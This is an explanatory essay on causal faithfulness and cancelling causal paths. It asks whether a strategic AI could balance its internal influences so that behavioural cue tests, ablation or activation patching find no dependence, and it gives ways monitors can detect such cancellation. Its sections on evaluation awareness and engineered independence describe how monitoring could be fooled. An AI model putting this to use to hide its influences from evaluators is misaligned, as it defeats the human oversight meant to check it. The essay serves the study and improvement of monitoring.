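# Could a strategic AI engineer coincidences that mislead causal monitoring?

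## What a causal test assumes when it finds no dependence

Causal monitoring means inferring what drives an AI system's behaviour from statistical dependences in its outputs or its internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes between input and output. An analyst can do this by only observing the system, or by changing an input or an internal value and seeing what else changes. People often want to show that something has no effect. For example, a hospital may want to know that a model's advice does not depend on the patient's surname, and a safety team may want to know that an internal component plays no part in a decision.

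When an analyst finds no statistical dependence between two quantities and concludes that neither influences the other, the conclusion holds only if real influences do not cancel. Exact cancellation looks like an unlikely accident in a system that nobody has tuned. But a strategic AI, one that chooses its behaviour partly for its effect on the people who evaluate it, might in principle balance its own influences so that a test finds nothing. Most of the relevant theory comes from statistics and the philosophy of science, where this concern long predates language models.

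### One behavioural test and one activation test

Suppose an evaluator gives a model multiple-choice questions and adds a cue to a randomly chosen half of them, a line in which the user remarks that the answer is probably B. This is a hard intervention, meaning that the evaluator sets a variable (cue or no cue) to a value and cuts it off from its usual causes, so nothing else about the questions can explain a difference in the answers. The model can choose B equally often with and without the cue even if the cue changes how it arrives at its answers. The cue could make the model defer to the user, which favours B, and also make it check option B more harshly, which counts against B. If these effects are the same size, they cancel out and the evaluator sees no difference in the share of Bs.

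Suppose an analyst suspects that one component in a network represents whether a request is dangerous, and that the model refuses on that basis. The analyst can try ablation, which removes or neutralises the component, or activation patching, which replaces its activation with the value it takes on another input, here a harmless request. If the model still refuses, the analyst may conclude that the component plays no causal role in refusal. That conclusion would be wrong if the activation promotes refusal by one route and inhibits it by another, because the intervention removes both effects, which may cancel out.

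Both examples show cancellation, in which two or more causal paths with opposite effects leave no net dependence between cause and effect. In near-cancellation, a dependence remains but is too small to detect with the available data.

### Graphs, separation and two assumptions

A causal graph is a diagram with no loops, whose arrows show which variables directly influence others. A path is any sequence of arrows that joins two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A variable on a path is a collider if both neighbouring arrows point into it, as C is in A → C ← B.

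Unlike any other variable on a path, a collider can create a dependence when it is held fixed, whereas holding an ordinary intermediate step fixed stops the dependence that runs through it. Suppose a model refuses a request if the topic looks dangerous or the text is garbled, and that danger and garbling are unrelated across all requests. Refusal is the collider here, and looking only at refused requests holds it fixed. Among those requests, danger and garbling are related, because if the text is legible, the topic was probably the reason for the refusal.

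Separation in a graph puts this into a rule. A set of variables S blocks a path if the path contains a non-collider that is in S, or a collider such that neither it nor anything downstream of it is in S. S separates two variables if it blocks every path between them. (The literature calls this d-separation.)

Two assumptions then connect the graph to the data. Under the causal Markov condition, variables that the graph separates are statistically independent given the separating set. The graph must include all common causes of its variables, because a missing one would produce dependences that the arrows cannot account for. Causal faithfulness is the converse assumption, that every independence in the data comes from separation in the graph. This sense of "faithfulness" is unrelated to whether a model's stated reasoning is honest.

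A monitor who finds no dependence and infers no influence is assuming faithfulness. Inferring some causal connection from a dependence relies instead on the Markov condition. Weinberger (2017), in *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences*, notes that general principles about causes and probabilities can support the Markov condition, whereas it is easy to imagine counterexamples to faithfulness.

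### A cancellation in three variables

The classic counterexample is medical. Birth control pills can raise the risk of thrombosis directly, but they also prevent pregnancy, which itself raises the risk. If the effects balance, pill-taking and thrombosis are independent. Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020), in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, who credit the example to Hesslow (1976), describe it with a linear model of three variables. With numbers filled in, such a model looks like this:

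X1 = e1

X2 = 0.8 × X1 + e2

X3 = −0.4 × X1 + 0.5 × X2 + e3

The noise terms e1, e2 and e3 are independent of one another, each with mean zero and variance 1. In the cue test, X1 could stand for how strongly the user pushes option B, X2 for how much the model defers to the user, and X3 for how strongly the model leans towards B.

The covariance of X1 and X3 is the direct effect plus the product along the indirect route: −0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0. Substituting the equation for X2 into the one for X3 cancels every X1 term, leaving X3 = 0.5 × e2 + e3. No test on X1 and X3 alone will find a dependence, whatever the sample size. Randomising X1 does not help, because nothing in this model influences X1.

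When X2 is fixed at a value x, X3 = −0.4 × X1 + 0.5 × x + e3, so each one-unit increase in X1 goes with a 0.4 decrease in X3 on average. Among cases with the same X2, the variance of X1 is 1/1.64, or about 0.61, so the covariance of X1 and X3 is about −0.24 and their correlation is about −0.30. That correlation is easy to detect, but interpreting it with a standard method leads to the wrong conclusion.

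The PC algorithm, the best-known method for recovering a causal graph from independence tests, starts by joining every pair of variables with a line. It deletes the line between two variables as soon as it finds that they are independent when some set of other variables (possibly empty) is held fixed. Here it deletes the line between X1 and X3, which are independent with nothing held fixed, and keeps the lines X1–X2 and X2–X3. But X1 and X3 become dependent once the analyst holds X2 fixed. This pattern indicates that X2 is a collider, so the algorithm draws X1 → X2 ← X3.

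It has omitted the arrow from X1 to X3 and reversed the arrow between X2 and X3. More data will not correct these errors, because with normally distributed noise the wrong graph can reproduce the data exactly. If X3 is a cause with variance 1.25, and X2 = 0.8 × X1 + 0.4 × X3 plus noise of variance 0.8, every variance and covariance stays the same.

The two graphs do imply different effects of interventions. If someone forces X2 up by one unit, X3 rises by 0.5 in the true system but does not change under the wrong graph. A joint intervention (hard interventions on several variables at once) that holds X2 constant while varying X1 would reveal the direct effect of −0.4.

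The null result is correct as a narrow claim about this population under these conditions, since changing X1 does not shift X3. But the balance depends on all three path strengths. If the effect of X2 on X3 falls from 0.5 to 0.3 in a new setting, X1 acquires a net effect of −0.16. An evaluator who had read the null as "X1 plays no part" would not expect this.

### Why cancellation looks improbable

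The standard defence of faithfulness comes from Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, whose book *Causation, Prediction, and Search* founded much of this field. If a, b and c are the strengths of X1 → X2, X2 → X3 and X1 → X3 respectively, the paths from X1 to X3 cancel exactly when c = −ab. The possible strengths fill a three-dimensional space, and the combinations that satisfy this equation form a surface with no volume, so the set has measure zero. Weinberger compares such a cancellation to hitting one particular, infinitely thin line on a board with an infinitely thin dart.

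The result also applies to other graphs and to models without linear equations. After others had covered linear models with normal noise, Meek proved a version for discrete variables in *Strong Completeness and Faithfulness in Bayesian Networks* (1995). Boeken, Forré and Mooij extended the argument beyond those two families in *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024).

A set of measure zero has zero volume, but it can still have positive probability. Someone who stands next to the dartboard and places the dart on the line by hand will hit it every time. Inferring zero probability from zero volume requires a premise about how the path strengths arise, which Weinberger takes from the philosopher Daniel Steel (2006). The premise is that each strength varies continuously, both on its own and when the values of any of the others are fixed.

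This condition can fail in two ways. First, the strengths might come from a short list of settings. If a, b and c are each independently +1 or −1 with equal chances, then c = −ab half of the time. Second, and more important for monitoring, something might set one strength in response to the others. If a process always chooses c = −ab, then once a and b are fixed at 0.8 and 0.5, c must be −0.4 and the cancellation is certain.

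A coordinator is anything that sets the strengths of causal paths so that they cancel. It can be a designer, a policymaker (some critics of faithfulness object that policymakers often seek exactly this balance), natural selection or an AI system. The result is an engineered independence, which is an independence between causally connected variables that some process creates and maintains. Steel's condition therefore replaces a vague worry about clever systems with the more tractable question of whether anything in or around the system adjusts one path in response to another. The measure-zero argument has no force until we answer that question. The answer can also differ between a test and ordinary use if a model has evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises, in words or only internally, that it may be under test.

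### Near-cancellation and sample size

Nobody tests with infinite data, so a coordinator does not have to be exact, and neither does an accident. How close is close enough follows from a short calculation. When the true correlation r is near zero, an estimate of it from n samples has a standard error of about 1/√n. A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a dependence if the estimate lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To clear that bar 80% of the time, the true correlation has to sit a further 0.84 standard errors out. So r√n has to be about 2.80, which gives

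n ≈ 7.85 / r²

The next table shows the formula applied to the three-variable example. Only the direct effect changes, while the indirect route stays at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

| Direct effect of X1 on X3 | Net covariance | Correlation r | Samples for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.18 | about 250 |
| −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.089 | about 990 |
| −0.35 | 0.05 | 0.045 | about 3,900 |
| −0.39 | 0.01 | 0.009 | about 98,000 |
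| −0.399 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | about 9.8 million |
| −0.40 | 0 | 0 | no number suffices |

At −0.39 the system is faithful, so the measure-zero argument does not rule it out. Yet an evaluator with 1,000 samples would detect the dependence only about 6% of the time, barely above the test's 5% false alarm rate. The same evaluator could detect the direct path with fewer than 100 samples by holding X2 fixed. The cancellation stays hidden mostly because the evaluator has not measured X2, or has measured it and interprets the resulting dependence as a sign that X2 is a collider.

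A null result should be reported with the smallest correlation the test could have detected. Finding no dependence in 1,000 samples means roughly that there is no correlation above 0.09, and a correlation below that can still reflect a good deal of influence.

### How much of the space lies near a violation

Near-cancellations, unlike exact ones, take up volume in the space of possible parameters. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2013) examines how large that volume is, using a stricter version of faithfulness from Zhang and Spirtes. A system is λ-strong-faithful if, whenever the graph does not separate two variables given a set of other variables, their correlation given that set is greater than λ in absolute value. A system that fails this condition has at least one dependence that a small sample would probably miss.

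In a first set of simulations, they drew 10,000 random graphs for each setting, gave each arrow a strength between −1 and 1 with all values equally likely, and computed every correlation. In small, sparse graphs of ten variables with two neighbours each on average, nearly all systems failed at λ = 0.1, about 90% failed at λ = 0.01 and about 70% at λ = 0.001. By the formula above, detecting a correlation of 0.01 takes 78,500 samples.

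These shares count a system as failing if even one of its non-separated correlations is small. With ten variables there are 45 pairs, each with 256 possible sets of other variables to hold fixed, which makes 11,520 correlations in total. A monitor who tests a single cause and a single effect is much less likely to run into a near-cancellation. With the same uniform strengths, the correlation between X1 and X3 in the three-variable graph falls within 0.01 of zero only a little over 1% of the time. So the results of Uhler and colleagues are a problem for anyone trying to recover a whole graph, but near-cancellation remains uncommon for one well-chosen test on a system that nobody has tuned. The failure rate also depends on the choice of a uniform distribution. Uhler and colleagues note that failures would be more frequent if strengths were concentrated near zero, and rarer if they were concentrated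 near the ends of the range.

Uhler and colleagues' comparison of graph shapes probably matters more for AI systems than their headline shares. In a tree, only one route connects any two variables, so effects cannot cancel, and a system fails only because some arrow is weak. They prove that at least 1 − (1 − λ)^(p−1) of the systems on a tree with p variables fail, which is about 9% for ten variables and λ = 0.01. They also studied a graph in which one source feeds p − 2 intermediate variables that all feed one final variable. For that graph, the exponent is (p − 2)(2^(p−3) + 1), and the bound exceeds 99.9% with the same p and λ.

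They then repeated the simulations with every arrow's strength at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in absolute value. Excluding weak arrows removed a large part of the failures in trees but made hardly any difference in graphs with parallel routes, because strong paths can cancel each other just as weak ones can. A neural network has many components side by side between input and output, so it looks much more like the parallel graph than like a tree. Showing that each component has a large effect would not rule out that their combined effect is close to zero.

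Uhler and colleagues cite a result by Robins and co-authors that the PC algorithm finds the right answer for any particular faithful system as the sample grows without limit, but that no fixed sample size is large enough for every faithful system. However large the sample, some faithful systems are too close to a violation of faithfulness for the data to tell the difference.

### Violations that leave a trace

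Zhang and Spirtes (2008) call a violation of faithfulness detectable if no causal graph is both Markov and faithful to the pattern of independences in the data. An analyst who finds such a pattern knows that something is wrong, though not necessarily what. A violation is undetectable if some false graph is both Markov and faithful to the pattern.

The three-variable cancellation is undetectable because X1 → X2 ← X3 accounts for every independence and every dependence. Adding a variable W to the indirect route makes the cancellation detectable, as Weinberger and Marx et al. both point out. The route is then X1 → X2 → W → X3, and a direct arrow from X1 to X3 still cancels it. X1 and W are independent given X2, so X2 cannot be a collider. X2 and X3 are independent given X1 and W, so W cannot be a collider either. That leaves a chain from X1 to X3 without colliders, which should make X1 and X3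 dependent. But they are independent, and no graph can reconcile these three facts without a cancellation.

Zhang and Spirtes proved that if no cancellation occurs within a triangle, meaning three mutually connected variables, every other failure of faithfulness is detectable. This includes failures that involve no cancellation, such as exclusive-or relations, in which the influence of two causes shows only when the analyst examines them together.

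An analyst can improve a test by measuring more of the steps between cause and effect, because whether a cancellation is detectable depends on which variables were recorded. W, for example, exposes the cancellation only if the analyst recorded it. The theorem also concerns exact independences. With finite data, an analyst may mistake a weak dependence for an independence and see a contradiction that comes from noise, or may miss a real contradiction.

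Weaker assumptions do not solve the problem with the triangle. Frugality, as described by Marx and colleagues, prefers the graph with the fewest arrows that still satisfies the Markov condition. In the worked example the true graph has three arrows and the false one has two, so frugality picks the false one. Uhler and colleagues mention another approach by Spirtes and Zhang, which assumes a milder form of faithfulness for triangles. It sometimes returns "undecidable", which may better reflect what a monitor can infer from the data.

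In a deterministic system, a test can also find no dependence between a cause and its effect. Weinberger observes that if A determines B and B determines C, then B and C are independent once A is held constant, even though B causes C. In a neural network without random elements, the input determines every later activation, so holding the input constant leaves no variation to correlate. This is one reason analysts intervene on activations as well as observing them.

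### How discovery methods fare

Recent benchmarks suggest that these problems matter in working software, though the evidence is more about weak dependences in general than about cancellation in particular.

*Since Faithfulness Fails* (Olko, Gajewski et al., 2025) studied methods that fit neural networks to predict each variable from its candidate causes, then search for the graph with the best score. These methods may still have the same problem, even though they do not run independence tests. The data came from known graphs with nonlinear relations. Even with six variables and an average of one neighbour each, only about half of the systems were faithful at λ = 0.03, and 20% at λ = 0.1.

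To find out how much a perfect search would help, Olko and colleagues built a method too slow for practical use. It trained a separate set of networks for each variable and each possible set of causes, using the same architecture that had generated the data, and then scored every possible graph on five variables. The graphs it recovered with 20 samples had a λ of around 0.2, while those that needed 8,000 samples all had a λ below 0.05. By 8,000 samples, the method had identified 35 of the 90 graphs, only one more than at 2,500, and almost 25% of the edges were still wrong on average.

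Four published methods, tested on 90 systems of ten variables, made more errors on systems with a lower λ, with a rank correlation of −0.46. The association is clear but leaves much of the variation in errors unexplained, and a low λ can come from a weak arrow as easily as from two strong paths that cancel out. Olko and colleagues conclude that the field needs a different approach. However, their experiments used only observational data, and they acknowledge that interventions might replace the need for faithfulness, so their evidence seems too weak to support that conclusion for anyone who can intervene.

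Stein, Penzel and colleagues (2026) built cancellation on purpose in *TCD-Arena*. Their test kit covers ten methods for time series and 33 ways of breaking the methods' assumptions, and the study ran about 30 million attempts at recovering a graph. Three of the 33 concern faithfulness. One shrinks all effects towards zero. The other two use a triangle in which the indirect path has strength 2v × 0.5 and the direct path has strength −v + d, with v drawn between 0.3 and 0.5. The researchers lower d from 0.2 to 0 in five steps, so the paths come closer to cancelling. With v = 0.4 and d = 0, the strengths are 0.8, 0.5 and −0.4, the same as in the worked example.

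Averaged over all 33 violations, the error in recovering links across time ranged from 0.41 for VARLiNGAM, the best single method, to 0.60 for PCMCI, where 0 is perfect and 1 means as many mistakes as there are true links. Methods based on independence tests, like PCMCI, tended to be less robust. A weighted combination of the methods reached 0.36. Most of the violations, such as missing values and measurement noise, have nothing to do with faithfulness. The averages therefore rank the methods for general use and don't show which handles cancelling paths best.

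Time series and neural networks share an advantage, which is that the order of the variables is known. Uhler and colleagues point out that faithfulness is not an issue in their three-variable model if one knows that X1 comes before X2 and X2 before X3. The analyst can estimate the effect of each variable on the later ones while holding the other earlier ones fixed, and this recovers both the −0.4 and the 0.5. A method loses this advantage if it drops X1 from the list of candidates as soon as one test finds it independent of X3. An analyst who knows the order of a network's layers also loses it if the activation corresponding to X2 was never recorded.

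## Control systems that keep a variable constant

A thermostat can make a room's temperature independent of the weather without anyone setting one causal path to cancel another. The heating works harder on cold days and less on mild ones, so a log of indoor temperatures shows almost no trace of the weather. An analyst who concluded from the log that the weather doesn't affect the room would be wrong, even though nobody had tried to mislead them.

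A thermostat is a control system, a device that uses energy to hold a quantity near a set value despite outside influences. Kennaway (2013) argues in *When causation does not imply correlation* that such systems violate faithfulness by working properly, and that they are common in machines and living things.

### An integrating controller

Kennaway's simplest example has four variables. P is the quantity under control (the room's temperature), and R is the reference, the value at which the controller should hold it. O is the controller's output (the heating), and D is the disturbance, meaning everything else that moves P (the weather). Two equations connect them:

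dO/dt = k × (R − P)

P = O + D

The first equation makes the output change at a rate proportional to the error, R − P. If the room is too cold, the heating keeps rising until the error is gone. Engineers call this an integrating controller because O adds up all past errors. The gain k sets how fast the controller reacts. The controller never measures D. D and O both influence P, and P influences O, so this causal graph contains a loop.

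If D rises by one unit and stays there, P jumps by one unit, the error turns negative, and O starts to fall. After t seconds, a fraction e^(−kt) of the excess in P remains. With a gain of k = 100, that is 37% after 0.01 seconds and less than 1% after 0.05 seconds. In the end O is one unit lower and P is back where it was.

In the simulation, Kennaway held R at zero and let D vary smoothly and at random, with a standard deviation of 1, on a timescale of about a second. The gain was 100 and the run lasted 1,000 seconds.

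| Pair | Direct causal link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| O and P | yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| D and P | yes, from D to P | 0.043 |
| O and D | none, only through P | −0.999 |

The correlations are close to zero where a direct link exists and close to −1 where there is none. With enough data to detect the 0.043 correlation, the PC algorithm would misclassify D as a collider, as it did X2 in the three-variable example, and draw O → D ← P, which means that the heating and the indoor temperature cause the weather.

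### Why retuning the controller does not help

All three correlations follow from the two equations. With R at zero, P equals −1/k times the rate of change of O. Over a run of length T, the average product of any quantity x and its rate of change is (x_end² − x_start²) / 2T. If x stays within bounds, this average shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer, so O and P are uncorrelated whatever the gain. The 0.002 is about the error expected from simulating in steps of 0.001 seconds.

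Since D = P − O, and P and O are uncorrelated, the variance of D is the sum of the variances of P and O. The correlation between P and D is therefore the standard deviation of P divided by that of D. In Kennaway's run, the standard deviation of D was 23.2 times that of P, which gives a correlation of 1/23.2, or 0.043. The same reasoning gives a correlation of −√(1 − 0.043²), or −0.999, between O and D.

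The measure-zero argument therefore does not apply here. In the three-variable example, a slight change to any path strength ended the cancellation, whereas O and P are uncorrelated across the whole range of gains, whether the gain is 50, 100 or 137. Kennaway adds that a delay between output and effect changes little, as long as the gain stays below about one divided by the delay.

The correlation between P and D, by contrast, is small but real. By the sample-size formula above, detecting a correlation of 0.043 takes about 4,200 independent samples. Kennaway treats anything below 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero in a run of this length, since slowly varying signals contain few independent samples. A longer run would settle whether the correlation differs from zero, but would not make it larger. Doubling the gain would roughly halve the correlation and so quadruple the data required, making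 the controller's effect harder to detect as its control improves.

Holding O fixed would expose the link, as holding X2 fixed did in the earlier example, because P then moves one for one with D. But this requires measuring D almost completely. Kennaway split D into a measured part with 90% of the variance and an unmeasured part with the rest. The correlation between P and the sum of O and the measured part would be 1 if all of D were measured, but it dropped to 0.13. P barely varies, so even a modest unmeasured influence varies far more than P does.

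Benchmarks provide little evidence of how well discovery methods handle this. Stein and colleagues, for example, leave to future work several sources of violation other than weak effects and cancelling paths.

### What pushing on the system reveals

Like observation, a hard intervention can miss what D does. An evaluator who sets D at random and reads P a second later will find no effect. This is correct for the settled value of P, but it doesn't show that D does nothing. In Kennaway's example, a candle next to a thermostat leaves the thermostat's own temperature unchanged but cools the rest of the room, because the furnace cuts back. An investigator who notices that the furnace slows down whenever the candle burns might look for a candle detector, but none exists.

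Watching O is the simplest remedy. If a push on P has no effect where a plain physical mechanism should have produced one, that is a reason to suspect regulation, and the next step is to look for something that moved in the opposite direction. Kennaway takes this procedure from the psychologist William Powers, who called it the Test for the Controlled Variable. The push has to be small and slow enough for the controller to handle, or there is no regulation to observe.

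Sampling faster than the controller settles also works, if the analyst compares the change in O with the level of P. Over a thousandth of a second, that change is exactly proportional to P. Over a second or more, D changes and the relation is lost. Comparing the levels of O and P is not enough, even with fast sampling. When Kennaway reran the example with disturbances ten times faster than the controller's settling time, O and P were still uncorrelated.

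The most direct method is to disable the regulation. If the evaluator holds O constant, P follows D one for one. Cutting off the sensor can do the same, because no controller can hold a variable steady without sensing it, but the effect on O depends on what the dead sensor reads. If it reads R, O stays constant. At any other reading, the controller registers a permanent error and O rises or falls until it hits a physical limit.

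Some systems keep a variable constant without a controller. Blom and Mooij (2021), in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, analyse a bathtub with a running tap and an open drain. If someone widens the drain, water leaves faster at first, but the level and the pressure then drop until the outflow matches the inflow again. In data recorded after the system settles, the outflow is therefore independent of the size of the drain. The graph that fits those data runs from inflow to outflow to pressure to level, although physically the level produces the pressure and the pressure drives the outflow. To detect such adaptation, Blom and Mooij recommend recording the variables over time while changing the input. Where that is impractical, they show that experiments on the settled system can sometimes suffice. If someone alters the mechanism that directly drives a variable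 and its settled value does not change, the system can adapt in this way.

The controller determines how independent the regulated signal is of disturbances. Desai, Parimi and Singh (2026), in *Feedback, condensation and induced confounding*, prove that with integrating control, under conditions that most well-designed loops meet, the signal's settled value carries no information about disturbances. They also list when this fails. A proportional controller, whose output is k × (R − P), always leaves some error. In Kennaway's setting with a gain of 100, a unit change in D would shift P by 1/101, or about 0.01. Because this shift is proportional to D, perfect measurements would give a correlation of 1 between D and P. With measurement errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1, the correlation would be about 0.1, which takes some 800 samples to detect. Saturation is another exception, since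 a heater already at full power cannot respond to further cold.

Feedback can make an effect appear reversed as well as hide it. Desai and colleagues describe a feedback loop between two variables in which raising the first by one unit eventually raises the second by one unit. Ordinary regression on the loop's operating data estimates this effect as −0.125, because noise circulates through both variables. When they injected their own random signal and used only the variation it caused, the estimate was 0.990. This method gives a monitor a practical alternative to shutting the regulation off.

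### The Watt governor and the choice of timescale

Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, uses the Watt governor to ask what kind of violation this is. The governor is a spindle that turns with a steam engine and carries two balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and partly close the throttle valve, so less steam reaches the engine and it slows down. When the engine slows too much, the same linkage opens the valve.

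Suppose the workload changes briefly at step 0 and the engine has settled by step 100. Every link in the causal chain from the workload at step 0 to the speed at step 100 transmits some influence, yet the final speed has practically no dependence on the initial disturbance. Unlike cancelling paths, this does not require any strengths to match, because the disturbance dies away as the loop corrects it. In Kennaway's controller, a momentary push on P would shrink to e^(−100) of its size in one second, leaving a dependence that is mathematically nonzero but too small for any experiment to detect.

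Weinberger follows Zhang and Spirtes in classing such failures as detectable, since no graph can fit data that include the intermediate steps. Kennaway considers the failures in his own examples undetectable, because their data do fit a graph, though a false one. They disagree because the answer depends on what the analyst recorded. Readings taken while the system recovers can show that no graph fits, but settled values may not.

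According to Weinberger, these violations do not threaten causal inference, because a different model is appropriate at each timescale. Before the governor settles, engine speed determines the angle of its arms. Once it has settled, the workload determines how much steam the engine needs, the steam determines the angle, and the angle determines the speed. Each model is correct at its own timescale, and the violation appears only when someone applies the short-run model to the settled system. Weinberger also says that turning on an oven is not a cause of the long-run temperature in a room with a thermostat. Someone who thinks causation is always transitive would disagree.

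This defence seems right for an engineer who knows how quickly the system settles. It is less reassuring to someone testing an unfamiliar system, who may not know which model suits the data. The settled model also describes the system only while the regulation lasts, so it can't be used to predict how cold the room would get if the furnace broke.

The duration of the disturbance also matters. The governor compensates for brief changes in workload, but a lasting change shifts the engine's speed. A tester who applied only brief changes would therefore miss that the engine's speed depends on workload.

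### Effects that change sign

Fang (forthcoming, 2027), in *When Dependence Disappears*, describes another way dependence can fade without anyone arranging it. In many nonlinear systems, the effect of one variable on another depends on the system's overall state. If the effect is positive in some states and negative in others, pooling data over a long period averages the two and may leave little visible dependence.

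Fang gives the example of a population of predators and prey with two phases, collapse and recovery. The number of predators affects the growth of the prey in both phases, but with opposite signs, so if the system spends equal time in each, predator numbers and prey growth look almost unrelated overall. The example is less convincing than the general point because Fang stipulates the change of sign. In Fang's description, predators suppress prey during the collapse and a decline in predators sets off the recovery, so fewer predators mean more prey in both phases.

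For example, suppose X and the noise e are each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and Y = 0.5 × X + e in one phase and −0.5 × X + e in the other. With equal time in both phases, the two effects average out and the correlation between X and Y is exactly zero. With a 55/45 split, the correlation is about 0.045, which takes about 3,900 samples to detect.

Fang argues that this needs no fine-tuning, because it arises from the way the system moves through its states. The argument is only partly convincing, since the positive and negative phases still have to carry similar weight, and Fang does not estimate how often they do. The theorem in the appendix to *When Dependence Disappears* applies to variables separated by long delays in systems that gradually lose all trace of their past. It therefore does not show that dependence vanishes at the short delays where the cause acts. Fang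 concedes that exact independence is rare and bases the argument on finite samples.

Averaging across phases can remove the correlation between X and Y while leaving them dependent. In the example with equal phases, Y is more spread out when X is large in either direction, and the correlation between X² and Y² is 0.2, which a few hundred samples would reveal. A general test for dependence could therefore succeed where a test for correlation fails. Splitting the data by phase is better still, if the analyst knows what the phases are.

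When the phases are unknown, Fang recommends convergent cross mapping, a method from ecology. It reconstructs the system's state at each moment from several past values of one variable, then checks whether the other variable has similar values at moments when the reconstructed states are similar. Critics have found that it can fail when the variables are synchronized or share a seasonal driver.

The same averaging could hide the effects of a hint in the cue test on a language model. If a user's hint raises the share of B answers on hard questions and lowers it on easy ones, the overall share might stay the same even without a controller. Reporting the results separately by difficulty would reveal both effects.

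### A regulated quantity in AI training

Engineers already use controllers of this kind when training language models. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to scores on its answers. This tends to reduce the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices of next word are. If entropy falls too far, the model stops exploring new answers. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for monitoring and controlling entropy throughout training.

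Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EntroPIC*, do this with a controller that has both a proportional and an integrating part. Learning from answers that score above average lowers entropy, and learning from those below average raises it. A coefficient α shifts weight between the two groups:

α = Kp × (current gap) + Ki × (sum of past gaps)

Each gap is the measured entropy minus its target. When entropy is too high, α rises and gives the better answers more weight, which brings entropy down. In the experiments, the proportional gain Kp was 1, the integral gain Ki was 0.01 and the target entropy was 0.1. Entropy stayed near the target while α kept changing. When the training data came from an earlier version of the model, the proportional part alone left a lasting error, and only the full controller kept entropy at the target.

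An auditor who wanted to know whether a change in the training data had affected exploration in such a run would learn very little from a flat entropy curve, because the controller would have compensated for any effect. The auditor would need to check the recorded values of α instead. Yang and colleagues publish both curves, so nothing is hidden in this case, but an auditor who did not know about the controller would have no reason to ask for the α curve.

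Engineering an independence can require very little knowledge of the system. A coordinator that makes two paths cancel by choosing c = −ab has to know a and b, or find them by trial and error. An integrating controller can work without knowing the path strengths or the source of the disturbance, provided it has repeated readings of the regulated quantity, an output strong enough to move that quantity, and enough time to correct each error. A monitor can look for each of these, and especially for any part of the system that receives the monitored quantity, or a close proxy for it, as an input.

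Many tests of AI models do not meet those conditions. In the cue test, the evaluator computes the share of Bs across hundreds of separate conversations. A model that answers each question without access to the others never receives that figure, so it cannot use feedback to correct it during the test. A training process that repeatedly measures a dependence and penalises it does have a feedback loop, even if the finished model has none.

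## A city that offsets faster roads with more police

A city resurfaces and widens its main roads. The better roads prevent some accidents, but they also encourage speeding, which at first causes more deaths than the better roads prevent. The city hires more police to patrol the new roads and raises the fines. Money is tight, so it pays for just enough enforcement to cancel the increase in deaths. A statistician who compares districts with and without the new roads finds no difference in traffic deaths.

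This example comes from Steel (2006), *Homogeneity, selection, and the faithfulness condition*. It has the same structure as the three-variable example, with road quality as X1, speeding as X2 and deaths as X3. Suppose that without extra police, better roads raise speeding with a strength of 1.2. Speeding raises deaths with a strength of 0.5, and better roads directly lower deaths with a strength of 0.4, so the net effect of better roads on deaths is 1.2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.2. Extra police weaken the link between roads and speeding. When they reduce its strength from 1.2 to 0.8, the net effect is zero.

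### Why cancellation may be likely

Steel wrote in response to the philosopher Nancy Cartwright and the economist Kevin Hoover. In *The Dappled World* (1999), Cartwright argues that people who design devices, social programmes or medical treatments try to eliminate unwanted side effects, by an explicit plan or by "less systematic fiddling". If they cannot remove a harmful effect, they strengthen something that offsets it. Hoover, in *Causality in Macroeconomics* (2001), adds that policymakers aim for the very combinations of path strengths that have measure zero, so these combinations become common to the extent that policy succeeds. Weinberger calls this the policymaker objection. Cartwright and Hoover reject faithfulness only where some process favours cancelling paths.

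Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026) extend the objection to engineered and evolved systems in general in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*. They write that cancellation is very likely in practice because real systems contain control mechanisms, though it may be unlikely in a randomly generated model. In their example, gene A affects gene C both directly and through gene B, which compensates so that C's activity stays stable when A is suppressed. They point to buffering in biochemical pathways, which is good evidence that compensation is common but weaker evidence of how closely the effects cancel.

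Andersen (2013) argues in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters* that evolution can produce balance without anyone intending it. Rational numbers have measure zero among the real numbers, yet people use them constantly because nobody picks numbers at random from the number line. Biologists don't pick organisms at random either. Organisms with badly balanced mechanisms tended to die out, and the survivors are often interesting to study because they stay stable.

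Andersen's main example is a group of sea slugs that live in estuaries, where salinity varies widely. The slugs can seal off their outer tissue, and two kinds of ion pump in their muscle cells together keep their internal salt balance steady. Internal and external salinity are therefore independent across the range the slugs normally encounter. Biologists find this independence puzzling because they already know that salt matters to slugs, but someone who had only the data would conclude that it doesn't.

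Andersen says that the measure-zero argument assumes all path strengths to be equally likely. The argument requires only Steel's weaker premise that path strengths vary continuously. That premise can hold even when most systems are close to balance, so evolution could make near-cancellation common while exact cancellation remained improbable. Andersen replies that near and exact cancellation mislead researchers equally, and that finding the experiment that would expose a slight imbalance usually requires already knowing the causal graph. This seems right for anyone with a limited sample.

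In Weinberger's example of an evolved balance, running heats the body but also causes sweating, which cools it. The two effects cancel only approximately. *A practical approach to illustrate the importance of the bodily energy and heat balances* reports a stable core temperature during moderate exercise, and calculates that without heat loss it would rise by more than 1°C an hour even at rest. But in *Effects of exercise in cool versus hot conditions*, female athletes who exercised for about 45 minutes warmed by 1.0°C in cool conditions and 2.1°C in hot ones. An experimenter who suspects this kind of balance can push the system harder, or test it in conditions where the compensation is weaker.

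### Steel's two conditions

Steel replies that wanting two paths to cancel does not make them cancel. Cancellation is assured if there is both selection, a process that pushes the path strengths towards values that cancel, and homogeneity, the absence of outside factors that scatter the strengths again.

The city's police budget might be an effective means of selection, but new cars, fuel prices and driving habits also change how strongly roads affect speeding or how deadly speeding is. These factors spread the path strengths around the balance and can also shift their average. If the link between roads and speeding tends to strengthen while the other links stay the same, deaths will start to rise with road quality again.

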